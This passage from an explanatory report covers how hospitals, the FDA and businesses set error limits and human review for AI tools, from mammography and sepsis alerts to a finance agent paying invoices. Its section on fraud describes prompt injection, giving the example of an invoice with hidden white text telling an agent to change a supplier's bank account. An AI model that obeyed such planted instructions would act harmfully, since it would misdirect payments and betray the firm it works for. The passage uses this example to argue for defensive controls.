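Machines have changed these limits. In 2003 the FDA approved the ThinPrep Integrated Imager, a device that helps a person screen slides, with a limit of 200 slides a day over at least eight hours. According to CAP Today, a competing device, the FocalPoint GS, got a limit of 170 about five years later. At 200 slides in eight hours, a screener averages 2.4 minutes per slide. This is feasible because with some devices the person reviews only the parts of the slide that the machine selects, so their accuracy depends on whether those parts include the abnormal cells.

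### One reader or two

In standard breast screening in Sweden, two radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify which mammograms needed both. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, so every mammogram still had a human reader. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists to look at, according to Lund University.

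The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that AI-supported screening reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44% and detected 29% more cancers. Using a single reader for every mammogram would have cut the number of readings by 50%, so a 44% reduction suggests that only a small minority got a second reader.

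Screening finds some cancers that would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers is not automatically a benefit. The trial's later results address this by counting interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) defines these as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some will have grown after the mammogram, but the readers missed others.

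HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The trial tested whether AI-supported screening was non-inferior to double reading, meaning no worse by more than a margin set in advance, and found that it was. The margin plays a similar role to the floor in the IDx-DR trial.

ecancer reports the result as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses, which is a less secure claim. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 cancers. A difference of 11 could easily be chance. A rough calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial is good evidence that the AI-supported system did not let many more cancers through, but it doesn't establish that it let fewer through.

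The evidence that AI improved sensitivity is stronger. Sensitivity was 73.8% with standard reading and higher with AI. epocrates reports a p-value of 0.031, so a gap that large would be unusual if the two methods were equally sensitive. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detection didn't come from recalling many more healthy women.

It is harder to tell which part of the AI system produced these results. For women in the AI group, risk scores guided the choice of readers, and the system also marked suspicious findings. The marks may account for much of the extra detection, while the risk score saved most of the work. A firm that used a risk score to remove its second reviewer, without giving the remaining reviewer similar help, could not assume it would get the same results.

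Interval cancers also show that an organisation can sometimes learn about missed errors by waiting for the consequences, without rechecking anything. In a business, a supplier will complain within weeks if an agent fails to pay, but may not report being paid twice.

### How many alerts for each case

Alerts on a hospital ward interrupt other work, and the same patient can set them off repeatedly. Mammograms, by contrast, arrive one at a time, and someone has to read them anyway. Alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, are well studied. The second version of the sepsis model from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

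Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied 227,091 visits at four US health systems. The score threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, even though each system had adjusted the model to its own patients. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases.

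The 60% also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour. Wong and colleagues excluded them because the model's scores are unreliable in that hour if no blood count is available. These patients made up 30% of all cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught only about 42% of cases.

Staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would occur within the next 12 hours. The figure falls to between 4 and 8 if an alert counts as correct whenever sepsis develops later in the same stay. That looser count may be reasonable for putting a patient on a watch list, but it is less useful to a nurse deciding whether to go to the bedside now.

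The number of false alerts depends on how they are counted as well as on the time limit. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the same model at three hospitals around Boston with an alert threshold of 25. When they counted each hospital stay once, the model flagged 62% of sepsis cases and produced 6 false alerts for every true one. When they assessed predictions hour by hour, that ratio rose to 24 to 1. Ward staff would see a ratio closer to the hourly one, unless the hospital limits repeated alerts.

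A single threshold also produced very different results across age groups. Among patients over 69, the software caught 67% of sepsis cases but flagged about a third of those without sepsis. Among patients under 34, it flagged fewer than 1% of those without sepsis but caught only 35% of cases. Neither problem is visible in the overall figures. Similarly, a payment agent with one confidence threshold for all suppliers could send reviewers too many invoices from new suppliers while missing most errors in invoices from familiar suppliers.

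Hospitals with too many alerts often silence repeats for several hours. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour silence would substantially reduce the number of alerts, though a large share of the remaining ones would still be false. More seriously, Tuttle and colleagues found that an early false alert can silence a later true one for the same patient. When they simulated an eight-hour silence, the model's ability to rank patients by risk fell almost to the level of chance. The simulation may overstate the harm, since a nurse who has responded to the early alert may watch the patient more closely.

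Raising the threshold also reduces alerts, but at the cost of more missed cases. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* has figures for 2,625 hospital patients, 86 of whom deteriorated. It compares a new model with NEWS2, a score that adds up points for abnormal vital signs such as pulse and breathing rate. The percentages in the study translate into the following approximate numbers, assuming that they all count patients:

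| Alert rule | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS2 of 7 or more | 33 | 53 | 172 |
| NEWS2 of 8 or more | 23 | 63 | 99 |
| NEWS2 of 9 or more | 15 | 71 | 52 |
| New model, amber alert | 17 | 69 | 21 |

Raising the NEWS2 threshold from 7 to 9 avoids about 120 false alarms but misses 17 or 18 more patients, or roughly seven fewer false alarms for each additional missed patient. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a missed patient and of a false alarm. The new model's amber alert is slightly better at catching patients than a NEWS2 threshold of 9 and raises fewer than half as many false alarms. Unlike moving the threshold, using a better score can reduce both missed patients and false alarms.

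NewYork-Presbyterian, a large hospital system, had used standard adult criteria for its sepsis alerts for women giving birth. These criteria fit labour poorly because labour itself raises the heart rate. The hospital switched to modified criteria with a heart-rate threshold of 120 beats a minute. Michaels, Stanaj, Genow and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of revised criteria set on electronic early-warning infection alerts*, report that the share of delivery visits with at least one alert fell from 7.5% (3,695 visits) to 1.9% (923 visits) across two periods of about eight months each.

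They found no case in which sepsis began without an earlier alert, so the change appears to have had no downside. But they reviewed only charts with a recorded sepsis diagnosis, so they would have missed any women whose sepsis wasn't recorded. Their abstract also doesn't give the number of charts reviewed, and zero missed cases would be reassuring out of 200 but would mean very little out of 5.

A system can also require several warnings before alerting anyone. In *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI*, this requirement reduced sensitivity from 93.05% to 88.19% and raised specificity from 80.09% to 96.75%. Of the patients the system flagged, 96.45% had sepsis. However, the figures imply that half the patients in the test had sepsis. If only 3.3% had it, as in the Boston hospitals, the same sensitivity and specificity would make about 48% of the alerts correct, compared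 with about 14% without the repeated warnings.

Adding triggers can increase the load just as quickly. In *Exploring the potential impact of adding upper limit single trigger MET thresholds*, researchers applied proposed limits to 389,352 past sets of vital signs at a children's hospital. A single extreme reading would summon the emergency team. Alerts would have risen from 1,707 to 5,623, and those for babies under one would have increased more than sevenfold. A firm can likewise test a proposed trigger on last year's invoices before adopting it.

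*From Sentiment to Signal*, a 2026 proposal for intensive care, starts with the number of alerts staff can handle. In its example, a 20-bed unit scores every patient six times a day, producing 120 scores. If 5% of them trigger an alert, staff get six alerts a day. If they agree to accept only two, the threshold must select no more than 1.7% of scores. This keeps the workload bearable, but it doesn't show that the missed cases are acceptable. If the best threshold within that limit still misses too many patients, the unit needs more staff or a better scoring method.

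### What sets off each trigger, and what gets past it

The triggers in these systems respond to an extreme value, a change, doubt about the measurement, risk or chance. Each has its own blind spot:

| What sets it off | Example | An error that gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| An extreme value | potassium of 6.4 | a wrong result within the normal range |
| A change | a rise of more than 14.4% since the last test | a small error, or any error in a patient with no recent result |
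| Doubt | a clot in the sample, an unusable photograph | a clean measurement of the wrong patient's blood |
| Risk | a high AI score on a mammogram | a cancer that the AI scores as low-risk and the single reader misses |
| Chance | a random recheck of negative smears | most individual errors, because the sample is small |

Every trigger except chance works only if someone anticipated what an error would look like. The contamination rule works because chemists know what EDTA does to potassium and calcium. Nobody at the Turkish laboratory had written a rule for small shifts caused by the voltage, so the shifted results looked normal. Specialists found the problem only because they were still checking results the software had passed.

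Random rechecks keep a small part of that protection after the specialists stop checking everything. Suppose a fault turns 30 potassium readings of 4.2 into 4.4 in one day. None of them is extreme, the change is under 5%, the analyser raises no flag and the patients are at low risk. If the laboratory rechecks a random 5% of released results, it has a 79% chance ($1 - 0.95^{30}$) of rechecking at least one of the 30. Each result still has only a 5% chance of a recheck, but once the laboratory finds one error, it can look for the cause and retest the others.

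But the second measurement has to be independent of the first. Running the sample again on the same analyser would probably give 4.4 again. A firm that checks an agent's payments with another copy of the same model may have this problem too, because both copies can misread an invoice in the same way.

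## Keeping approved diagnostic software within its limits

The IDx-DR trial tested one locked version of the software on patients at ten clinics. A later version might be more or less accurate, and so might the same version in a clinic with older patients or a different camera. A manufacturer knows when it has changed its software and can test the new version before releasing it, but a change in the patients may go unnoticed. The FDA has published detailed advice on planned changes to software, but it is still working out what to ask of manufacturers when the software stays the same and the conditions in which it is used change.

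### Approving a change in advance

A US manufacturer generally needs a new FDA submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining an AI model on new data can be such a change, so a company that retrains every year might have to apply every year. Since December 2022, the law has offered an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews this plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

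The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), explains what a plan should contain, and the August 2025 edition keeps the same three parts. FDA staff stressed in a webinar on the guidance, *Final Guidance* (2025), that plans are optional, and a manufacturer without one can still submit each significant change separately.

The first part of the plan lists the modifications. The FDA wants a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test, such as retraining to improve accuracy, accepting images from another make of scanner, or improving results for a group of patients who were scarce in the original data. All of them must stay within the device's intended use. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the software, whether the software will update itself, and whether every hospital will get the same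 update. If updates differ, two hospitals with the same product can run different models, so one hospital's test results may not apply to the other.

The second part, the modification protocol, covers data, retraining, performance tests and the release of updates. The manufacturer describes how it will collect new cases, who will decide the right answers, and how it will keep the test cases away from the people training the model. It also states what will trigger retraining, such as a set amount of new data, signs of drift or a scheduled date.

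Even well-guarded test cases lose their value if the manufacturer uses them repeatedly. Suppose a company trains ten new versions, tests them all on the same 500 diseased patients and releases the one with the highest score. If all ten have a true sensitivity of 85% and make unrelated errors, the best will score about 87.5% on average, by luck. Related versions tend to make similar errors, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. The FDA asks manufacturers who reuse test data how they will guard against this.

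The protocol must also set acceptance criteria in advance. If a new version fails them, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change. The manufacturer may repeat the test only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. Like the Turkish laboratory's rule on repeated tests, this restriction stops the manufacturer from testing until a version passes by chance.

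The third part is the impact assessment, which covers the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others. Changes that are harmless separately can cause problems together. For example, one update might make the software more tolerant of blurred images, and another might add support for a cheaper camera that produces more of them. A company that tested each update separately could miss the errors that appear when a clinic has both.

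### Fewer false alarms, but not at any price

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive-care software that analyses heart rhythm, blood pressure and oxygen levels, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the software to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, the manufacturer may release the new version only if false alarms fall significantly and sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original version's. This is a non-inferiority margin, like the one in the Swedish mammography trial.

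The FDA leaves the numbers in the example blank, as y% and z%, although it expects a real plan to have specific criteria whenever possible. Suppose the original software detects 90% of unstable episodes and the margin is three percentage points. The manufacturer then has to show that the new version detects more than 87%, allowing for chance. If the new version detects 445 of 500 test episodes, its measured sensitivity is 89%, but the 95% confidence interval extends down to about 86%, so it fails. If it detects 1,780 of 2,000 episodes, which is also 89%, the whole interval is above 87% and it passes. (This treats the original's 90% as exactly known. A better test would run both versions on the same episodes.)

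Choosing the margin means weighing harm as well as statistics. In a hospital with 1,000 unstable episodes a year, losing three percentage points of sensitivity would mean 30 more missed episodes. Fewer false alarms might be worth some of that loss, particularly if they make nurses quicker to respond to real alarms. But sensitivity and the false-alarm rate measure only the software's performance, so neither would show whether nurses responded faster.

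The version the manufacturer uses for comparison also matters. If each update only had to be within three percentage points of the last one, five updates could take sensitivity from 90% to 75% without failing a test. In the FDA's example, the manufacturer compares the updated device with the original. The agency also recommends testing against the most recent version, which would reveal an update that loses much of an earlier improvement.

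The law has a similar protection for the equivalence route that EyeArt and AEYE-DS used. A company that claims equivalence to a device with a change control plan must compare its product with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. A modified version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission, so a series of updates that only the manufacturer has checked can't lower the standard.

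### What forces a new submission

A manufacturer has to meet two conditions to use its plan. The change must be on the list, and the company must have carried it out by the methods and to the standards in the protocol. The FDA's hypothetical examples show how this works:

| Device | Change | New submission? |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | retraining cuts false alarms, and sensitivity stays within the margin | no |
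| Patient monitor | the company also wants to claim that the software predicts instability before it begins | yes |
| Skin-lesion software | it runs on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum | no |
| Skin-lesion software | it uses a heat-sensing camera that is not in the plan | yes |
| Skin-lesion software | patients use it themselves instead of primary care staff | yes |
| Ventilator advice | the planned retraining goes ahead, but with a different reference standard from the one in the plan | probably |

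The plan contained no method for testing the early predictions of instability in the second row, although such predictions may sound like a pure improvement. Accuracy in detecting a present emergency does not show how often a forecast of a future one is wrong. A business would face the same problem if a vendor's update allowed its payment agent to negotiate payment terms. The agent's payments might be as accurate as before, but the firm would have no evidence of how well it negotiates.

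The failure in the ventilator example is subtler. The company made the change it had promised, but judged the result against a different reference standard. If the new standard is more lenient, the software can appear to improve without making better recommendations. A firm that changes how it grades its agent's work should therefore regrade some of the old work by the new method before comparing results.

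If a manufacturer departs from an authorised plan, the FDA would generally treat the device as adulterated and misbranded, and it can ask a court to stop sales or have the products seized. Minor changes that would never have needed a submission don't count as departures, but the manufacturer still has to document them.

### When the patients change and the software doesn't

A change control plan mostly covers changes the manufacturer makes to the software, but drift can alter the error rate even if the manufacturer changes nothing. For example, suppose diagnostic software finds 90% of cases in patients under 70 and 75% in older patients. If a fifth of the ill patients are over 70, its overall sensitivity is 87%. If a retirement community opens nearby and that share rises to half, sensitivity falls to 82.5%, even though the software performs as well as before in each age group.

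In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices from design to use in hospitals. The guidance covers how developers should manage their products after they reach the market, according to Citeline's *FDA Drops Draft Guidance For AI-Enabled Medical Device Developers*. In *AI as health care*, the law firm Hogan Lovells describes a growing expectation that developers will monitor performance to detect problems such as drift.

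The FDA then asked for public comment on how such monitoring works in practice, in a request that the law firm Covington dates to 30 September 2025 (*FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). In the *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the agency writes that developers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past cases or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. It asks what should trigger a more intensive evaluation, how organisations define and respond to a decline in performance, and how they balance automated monitoring with expert review. It proposes no answers and states that the document is neither draft guidance nor a change in policy.

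The FDA mentions changes in input and output as possible signs of drift. Both are easy to track because neither requires anyone to know the right answer. A hospital can see within days that its patients are older or that the software is flagging more of them, but it cannot determine the error rate from these changes.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients have a disease, and the software finds 90 of them and wrongly flags 45 healthy people, for a total of 135 flags. If the total rises to 180, the software may be raising twice as many false alarms. Or the disease may have become more common, affecting about 15% of patients instead of 10%, while the software's accuracy stayed the same. The total can also stay at 135 while the software gets worse, if it misses ten more ill people and flags ten more healthy ones. To tell these situations apart, someone has to determine whether the disease is present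 in at least a sample of patients, including some whom the software cleared.

### Are existing quality systems enough?

Device makers must already run quality systems, which are documented procedures for designing products, handling complaints and correcting faults. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that trade groups answered the FDA's request by arguing that these systems are sufficient. AdvaMed, which represents medical technology companies, opposed a new framework just for AI. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association pointed out that existing rules require companies to monitor feedback, handle complaints, control faulty products and make improvements. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, added that manufacturers already examine device logs and complaints.

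The manufacturers' association makes a reasonable argument about structure. A company could add a random audit to its quality system, and a separate framework might require it to file much of the same information twice. But the rules the association lists depend heavily on somebody noticing a problem, and many diagnostic errors are hard to notice. IDx-DR missed disease in 25 people in its trial. In ordinary use, the device logs would have recorded normal-looking results for them, and they would have been told to come back in a year, so few would have had any reason to complain.

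The FDA seems aware of this gap. In its change control guidance, the agency asks manufacturers how they will track misdiagnoses not serious enough to count as adverse events. The existing quality system may be the right place to track them, but a company would still need to measure its error rate, which takes more than collecting complaints.

According to RAPS, the American Hospital Association asked the FDA to update its system for reporting harm from devices, which has categories for malfunction, injury and death but none for risks specific to AI, such as drift. A hospital whose software has slowly become less accurate might struggle to report this as a malfunction, since the software is running normally. The Health Innovation Alliance, whose members include patient advocates and health care providers, favoured the FDA's existing risk-based approach, but gave mandatory studies after approval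 as an example of a suitable control for high-risk devices.

### What changed in 2026

The lifecycle guidance is still a draft, so manufacturers have an indication of what the FDA wants but no settled text. On an earlier agenda, the FDA had put the final version on its B-list, for documents it would publish if resources allowed. MedTech Dive reported that Michelle Tarver, who runs the agency's device centre, planned to issue it. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it is now among the agency's top priorities for the 12 months from October 2026.

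The FDA regulates only some of the AI used in health care as medical devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), so some software may not undergo FDA review. In January 2026, the agency revised its guidance on decision-support software, which gives clinicians recommendations. Under the previous version, a product could be less likely to qualify for an exemption if it was highly automated or if the clinician had little time to decide. The revision removed both considerations, according to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026). Clinicians are less likely to catch a mistake in either situation, so the change puts more responsibility on hospitals to test the software themselves.

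The FDA commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, also planned to eliminate at least half of the agency's guidance documents on software and digital health, without specifying which. According to Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), he also stressed monitoring after products reach the market. Combining lighter review before approval with more monitoring afterwards could be sensible, because trials can't anticipate every change in a hospital, but it works only if the monitoring is in place first.

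In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The paper also covers agents and outlines several possible ways to match monitoring to risk. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two scales for judging risk. One runs from software that only informs to software that acts entirely on its own, and the other measures how much harm a wrong output could do.

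Many of these devices depend on a general-purpose model from another company, so an update to that model could change a device that its manufacturer has not altered. Manufacturers may therefore have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own product, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A business that buys an agent is in much the same position. The FDA's paper sets no requirements, and the agency invited comments until 19 October 2026.

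### What a hospital has to check for itself

Even a well-tested product can need different settings in different hospitals, as Epic's sepsis model did, so each hospital has to find out how the product performs on its own patients.

One way to do this is shadow deployment, in which the software processes real cases but clinicians don't act on its output. Mondaq lists this among the FDA's options for confirming that a generative AI device works. Shadow deployment also prevents staff responses from making correct alerts look like false alarms, as happens when a nurse responds to an alert by treating an infection early and the patient never develops sepsis.

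A single hospital may have too few cases to measure a tool's sensitivity precisely. Suppose a hospital runs a tool silently until it has 100 confirmed cases, and the tool catches 80. The 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is about 71% to 87%. The hospital could not tell whether the tool was nearly as good as a manufacturer's claim of 87% or had fallen below a floor of 75%. Several hospitals could pool their results to get a narrower interval, but the pooled average might hide one hospital where the tool works badly.

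When manufacturers update diagnostic software, the FDA recommends that they tell users what has changed and how the current version performs. It also asks whether users will be able to decline an update. A hospital that can't decline updates should at least keep a set of its own past cases to run through each new version. It already knows the right answers for those cases, so it can check the results quickly.

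Deciding when to stop using a tool is harder. The FDA asks manufacturers whether they will have criteria for returning to an earlier version, but leaves the criteria to them. A fixed error rate would be a poor trigger on its own, because the harm from pausing depends on what replaces the software. Suppose an eye-screening tool's sensitivity falls from 87% to 80%. Among 100 people with disease, it would find 80. If the clinic switched it off and only 50 of the 100 saw an ophthalmologist instead, about 37 would be found, even at 73% sensitivity, the highest of the three figures Abràmoff and colleagues cite for ophthalmologists. The clinic would probably do better to keep the tool running, have a specialist read the photographs of people the tool clears, and pause it only if the specialist could not keep up or the errors became much worse.

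## Sorting an agent's actions by what a mistake costs

An eye-screening tool has only one job, but an agent in a business has many, and its mistakes range from trivial to very expensive. Take an invented company whose finance agent carries out 10,100 actions a week:

| Action | Number a week | Error cost | Cost to review one | Time to review one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small refund to a customer | 6,000 | $40 | $4 | 4 minutes |
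| Invoice payment | 4,000 | $2,000 | $6 | 6 minutes |
| Change of a supplier's bank details | 100 | $60,000 | $30 | 30 minutes |

Suppose the agent makes 100 mistakes in one week, an error rate of about 1%. If all 100 are refunds, they cost the company $4,000. If 90 are refunds and 10 are changes of bank details, they cost $603,600, about 150 times as much, even though the error rate is the same.

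Holding every kind of action to the same error rate wouldn't solve the problem. If 1% of each kind went wrong, the company would lose $2,400 a week on refunds, $80,000 on invoices and $60,000 on bank details. The one wrong change of bank details would cost 25 times as much as all 60 wrong refunds.

### How an agent's mistakes differ from a wrong diagnosis

An average error rate also doesn't show whether mistakes are spread out or happen all at once. If an agent handles 6,000 refunds a week, a 1% error rate could mean 60 unrelated mistakes every week, or 99 weeks without a mistake and then one in which the agent misreads a new returns policy and gets all 6,000 wrong. The average loss is $2,400 a week in both cases, but the bad week costs $240,000.

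Diagnostic software can also repeat a fault, as the Turkish laboratory found when its potassium readings shifted, but an agent may finish thousands of actions before anyone looks at the first. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents' speed makes it hard to detect and stop unauthorised actions before they cause harm.

One mistake can also spoil later actions that are correct in themselves. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents a stock figure, which leads to orders that are too large or too small in later steps. In the invented company, a wrong bank account number would misdirect every later payment to that supplier. Each payment would still match its invoice, so an auditor comparing the two would count them all as correct. The company should therefore include the misdirected money in the error cost of the bank account change.

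Fraud is another difference. Patients have little reason to alter their eye photographs to get a particular result, but people do send false invoices. They can also try prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a document or web page that the agent will read. An invoice might contain an instruction in white text to replace the supplier's account number.

The error rate on past invoices is a poor guide to the risk of fraud. Suppose a certain layout makes the agent misread the payee, and 1 in 100,000 genuine invoices has that layout. A test on 5,000 past invoices would have only about a 5% chance of including one. But a fraudster who discovered the layout could use it on every invoice they sent.

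IDx-DR also has a short list of possible outputs, so a trial can check how often each one is wrong. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) point out in *Agent-Native Applications* that code and workflow rules largely limit what ordinary software will do. An agent built on a language model chooses its actions as it goes, and its rarer choices can include unsafe tool use or unintended disclosures. No test could cover everything such an agent might try, but the company can control which tools it has, so the tools are a good place to start.

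### Listing what the agent can do

The company should list every tool the agent can use and separate those that only read information from those that also change something. It should then divide each tool that makes changes by field, because the same tool can make both harmless and very costly mistakes. Part of the finance agent's list might look like this:

| Tool | Field | What a mistake does |
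|---|---|---|
| Supplier records | memo line | a colleague reads a wrong note |
| Supplier records | payment terms | the company pays some bills early or late |
| Supplier records | bank account | later payments go to the wrong account |
| Payments | payee | the wrong company receives the money |
| Payments | amount | the supplier receives too much or too little |
| Email | recipient | a stranger may read confidential information |

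If the company listed "update supplier record" as one action, it would have to either review every change to a memo line or let the agent change bank accounts without review.

Read-only tools still belong on the list. An agent that can read payroll records and send email can leak salaries, and either tool would be less dangerous alone.

For each risky field, the company should also note where the value comes from. An account number in a signed contract deserves more trust than one in a recent email. IMDA recommends taint tracing, which maps how untrusted information moves through a system. It might show that text from any incoming invoice can end up in the bank account field.

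Some mistakes don't show up in any single field. Oracle, which sells business software, gives the example of an agent that finds two active suppliers called Northwind Services. The agent could get the amount and date right and still pay the wrong supplier. Oracle suggests that the agent ask the user which supplier number they mean.

Oracle also warns about retries. If the agent sends a payment and the confirmation gets lost, it may conclude that the payment failed and send it again. The second payment is a duplicate, even though every field in it is correct. A company should therefore mark the actions that would do harm if repeated, and have the software check for an earlier copy before each one.

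If the agent can give work to other agents, their tools belong on the list too. An agent that operates a computer by clicking and typing can do whatever a person could do on that computer, so its list can't be completed. For work involving money, it's probably better to give the agent a few narrow tools, such as one that can only refund an existing order to the card used to pay for it.

### Decisions the law reserves for people

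Before estimating any costs, the company should mark the decisions that the law requires a person to make or check. These requirements depend on the kind of decision, so they apply even if the agent is very accurate.

California's governor signed a law of this kind, SB 947, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The legislation tracker GovBuddy reproduces the text in *SB 947* (2026). Under the law, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system when it disciplines or dismisses someone. If the employer relies primarily on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision, using the data behind the output or other evidence such as personnel files and interviews. The employer may not use the output if nobody can corroborate it, or if the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

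This could affect even a finance agent, such as one that flags an employee's expense claims as false. The company couldn't dismiss the employee because of the flag alone, so a manager would have to look at the receipts or talk to the people involved. If the flag was still the main reason for the dismissal, the company would have to tell the employee so in writing and confirm that a person had reviewed the decision. The employee could also ask for a description of the data about them that the system had used, which the company could provide only if it had kept adequate logs.

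Once it is clear in a dispute that the employer used an automated system, the employer has to show that it followed these rules or didn't rely primarily on the system. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500. The ban has no exception for workers who consent, although GovBuddy's summary suggests that it does. The law does exempt employees whose union contract explicitly waives it and meets certain other conditions.

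The law doesn't define "primarily relies", and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* predicts that the courts will test the phrase. It's unclear whether a manager who reads an agent's report, glances at one receipt and agrees has primarily relied on the report. A cautious employer would apply the stricter procedure to any dismissal that starts with an agent's flag.

Another California measure, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

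Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A written procedure telling a clerk to check the output isn't enough if the system gives the clerk no way to check it.

The EU has delayed this duty, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment that delayed it took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers. The stand-alone group includes systems used in employment, education and access to essential services, and the National Law Review adds credit assessment. These summaries don't list paying a supplier as a high-risk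 use. If the company later lets its agent decide which individual customers may buy on credit, it will need to check whether Article 14 applies.

Singapore's framework, which MDDI launched in January 2026, is guidance rather than law. It counts payments among the irreversible actions that may need human approval. Taken literally, this would send all 4,000 of the finance agent's invoices and all 6,000 refunds to a person every week. But IMDA also describes a looser arrangement in which only payments above an amount the organisation sets in advance need approval. It also suggests requiring approval for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.

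Neither SB 947 nor Article 14 sets an acceptable error rate. In its chapter on assessing risk, IMDA asks organisations to consider how much error a use can tolerate, but doesn't give a number. A company has to work out its own acceptable rate from what its mistakes cost.

### Estimating the error cost

The direct loss is the money or goods that leave the company because of the mistake. For a small refund, the estimate can include only this loss. The average refund is $40, and the company won't try to recover it from the customer, so the error cost is $40.

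The error cost for invoices takes more work to calculate because the company can often recover the money. Suppose that of every 10 wrong payments, 8 go to familiar suppliers who return the money after about $100 of staff time each. The company never recovers the other 2, which average $9,600. The total loss is $800 plus $19,200, or $20,000, so the error cost is $2,000 per wrong payment.

For a change of bank details, the largest factor is how long the mistake goes unnoticed:

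$$\text{error cost} = \text{weekly payments} \times \text{weeks until discovery} \times \text{share not recovered} + \text{other costs}$$

Suppose the company pays a typical supplier $20,000 a week, and the supplier complains after four weeks. By then $80,000 has gone to the wrong account, and the bank recovers 30% of it, leaving a loss of $56,000. Investigating the mistake and compensating the supplier for the delay cost another $4,000, which brings the total to $60,000.

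If the company discovered the mistake after one week instead, the same calculation would give an error cost of $18,000, which is 70% lower, with no change in the agent's accuracy. The company could catch the mistake this early by asking the supplier to confirm that the first payment after any change had arrived.

A customer who received an undeserved refund will almost certainly not complain. How soon a company discovers mistakes like this depends on its own inspections, so a company that rarely inspects should assume a long delay.

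It is easy to overestimate how reversible an action is, because restoring a record doesn't always undo what happened in the meantime. An agent can move a meeting it booked for the wrong day, but it can't undo the disclosure if it emails a confidential contract to a competitor. IMDA notes that a change to a record may be hard to reverse if it has triggered a contract or a sale. The company should ask whether it could restore the situation before the mistake, and how much that would cost.

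Harm to other people belongs in the estimate even if the company never pays for it. A small supplier whose payment is misdirected for a month may have to borrow to pay its staff. The company might use the supplier's extra interest as a rough measure of that harm and include it in the $4,000 in the example. If the company leaves such harms out, its estimate will be too low whenever somebody else bears the loss, and it will be more likely to let the agent act alone.

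These estimates will be rough, but they only need to be accurate enough to decide how to handle each action. If a wrong invoice payment might cost between $1,000 and $4,000, the company should check what it would decide at each figure. Further research is worthwhile only if the decisions differ.

An average can also mislead if the cost varies widely within one kind of action. When an agent pays invoices, for example, a mistake on a $300,000 invoice could cost as much as hundreds of mistakes on $300 invoices. Because the amount is visible before the agent pays, the company can treat large invoices as a separate kind of action.

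### When nobody can put a price on it

Some mistakes have no sensible price. For example, an agent that sends a customer's new address to a violent former partner could get someone killed. Leaving the cost blank is the worst approach, because a spreadsheet will probably treat the blank as zero.

A lower bound on the cost of a mistake is often enough to decide whether an action needs review. The company might not know how much a privacy breach would harm the people affected, but it may know that notifying them and investigating would cost at least $5,000. If that alone makes a $6 review worthwhile, the company doesn't need to estimate the rest.

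If a company can't estimate even the minimum cost of a mistake, it can rank the agent's actions instead. Dayos, an automation company in Singapore, did this before using an agent to handle its own employees' IT requests. According to IMDA, it scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo the mistake, and whether human review was realistic at each step.

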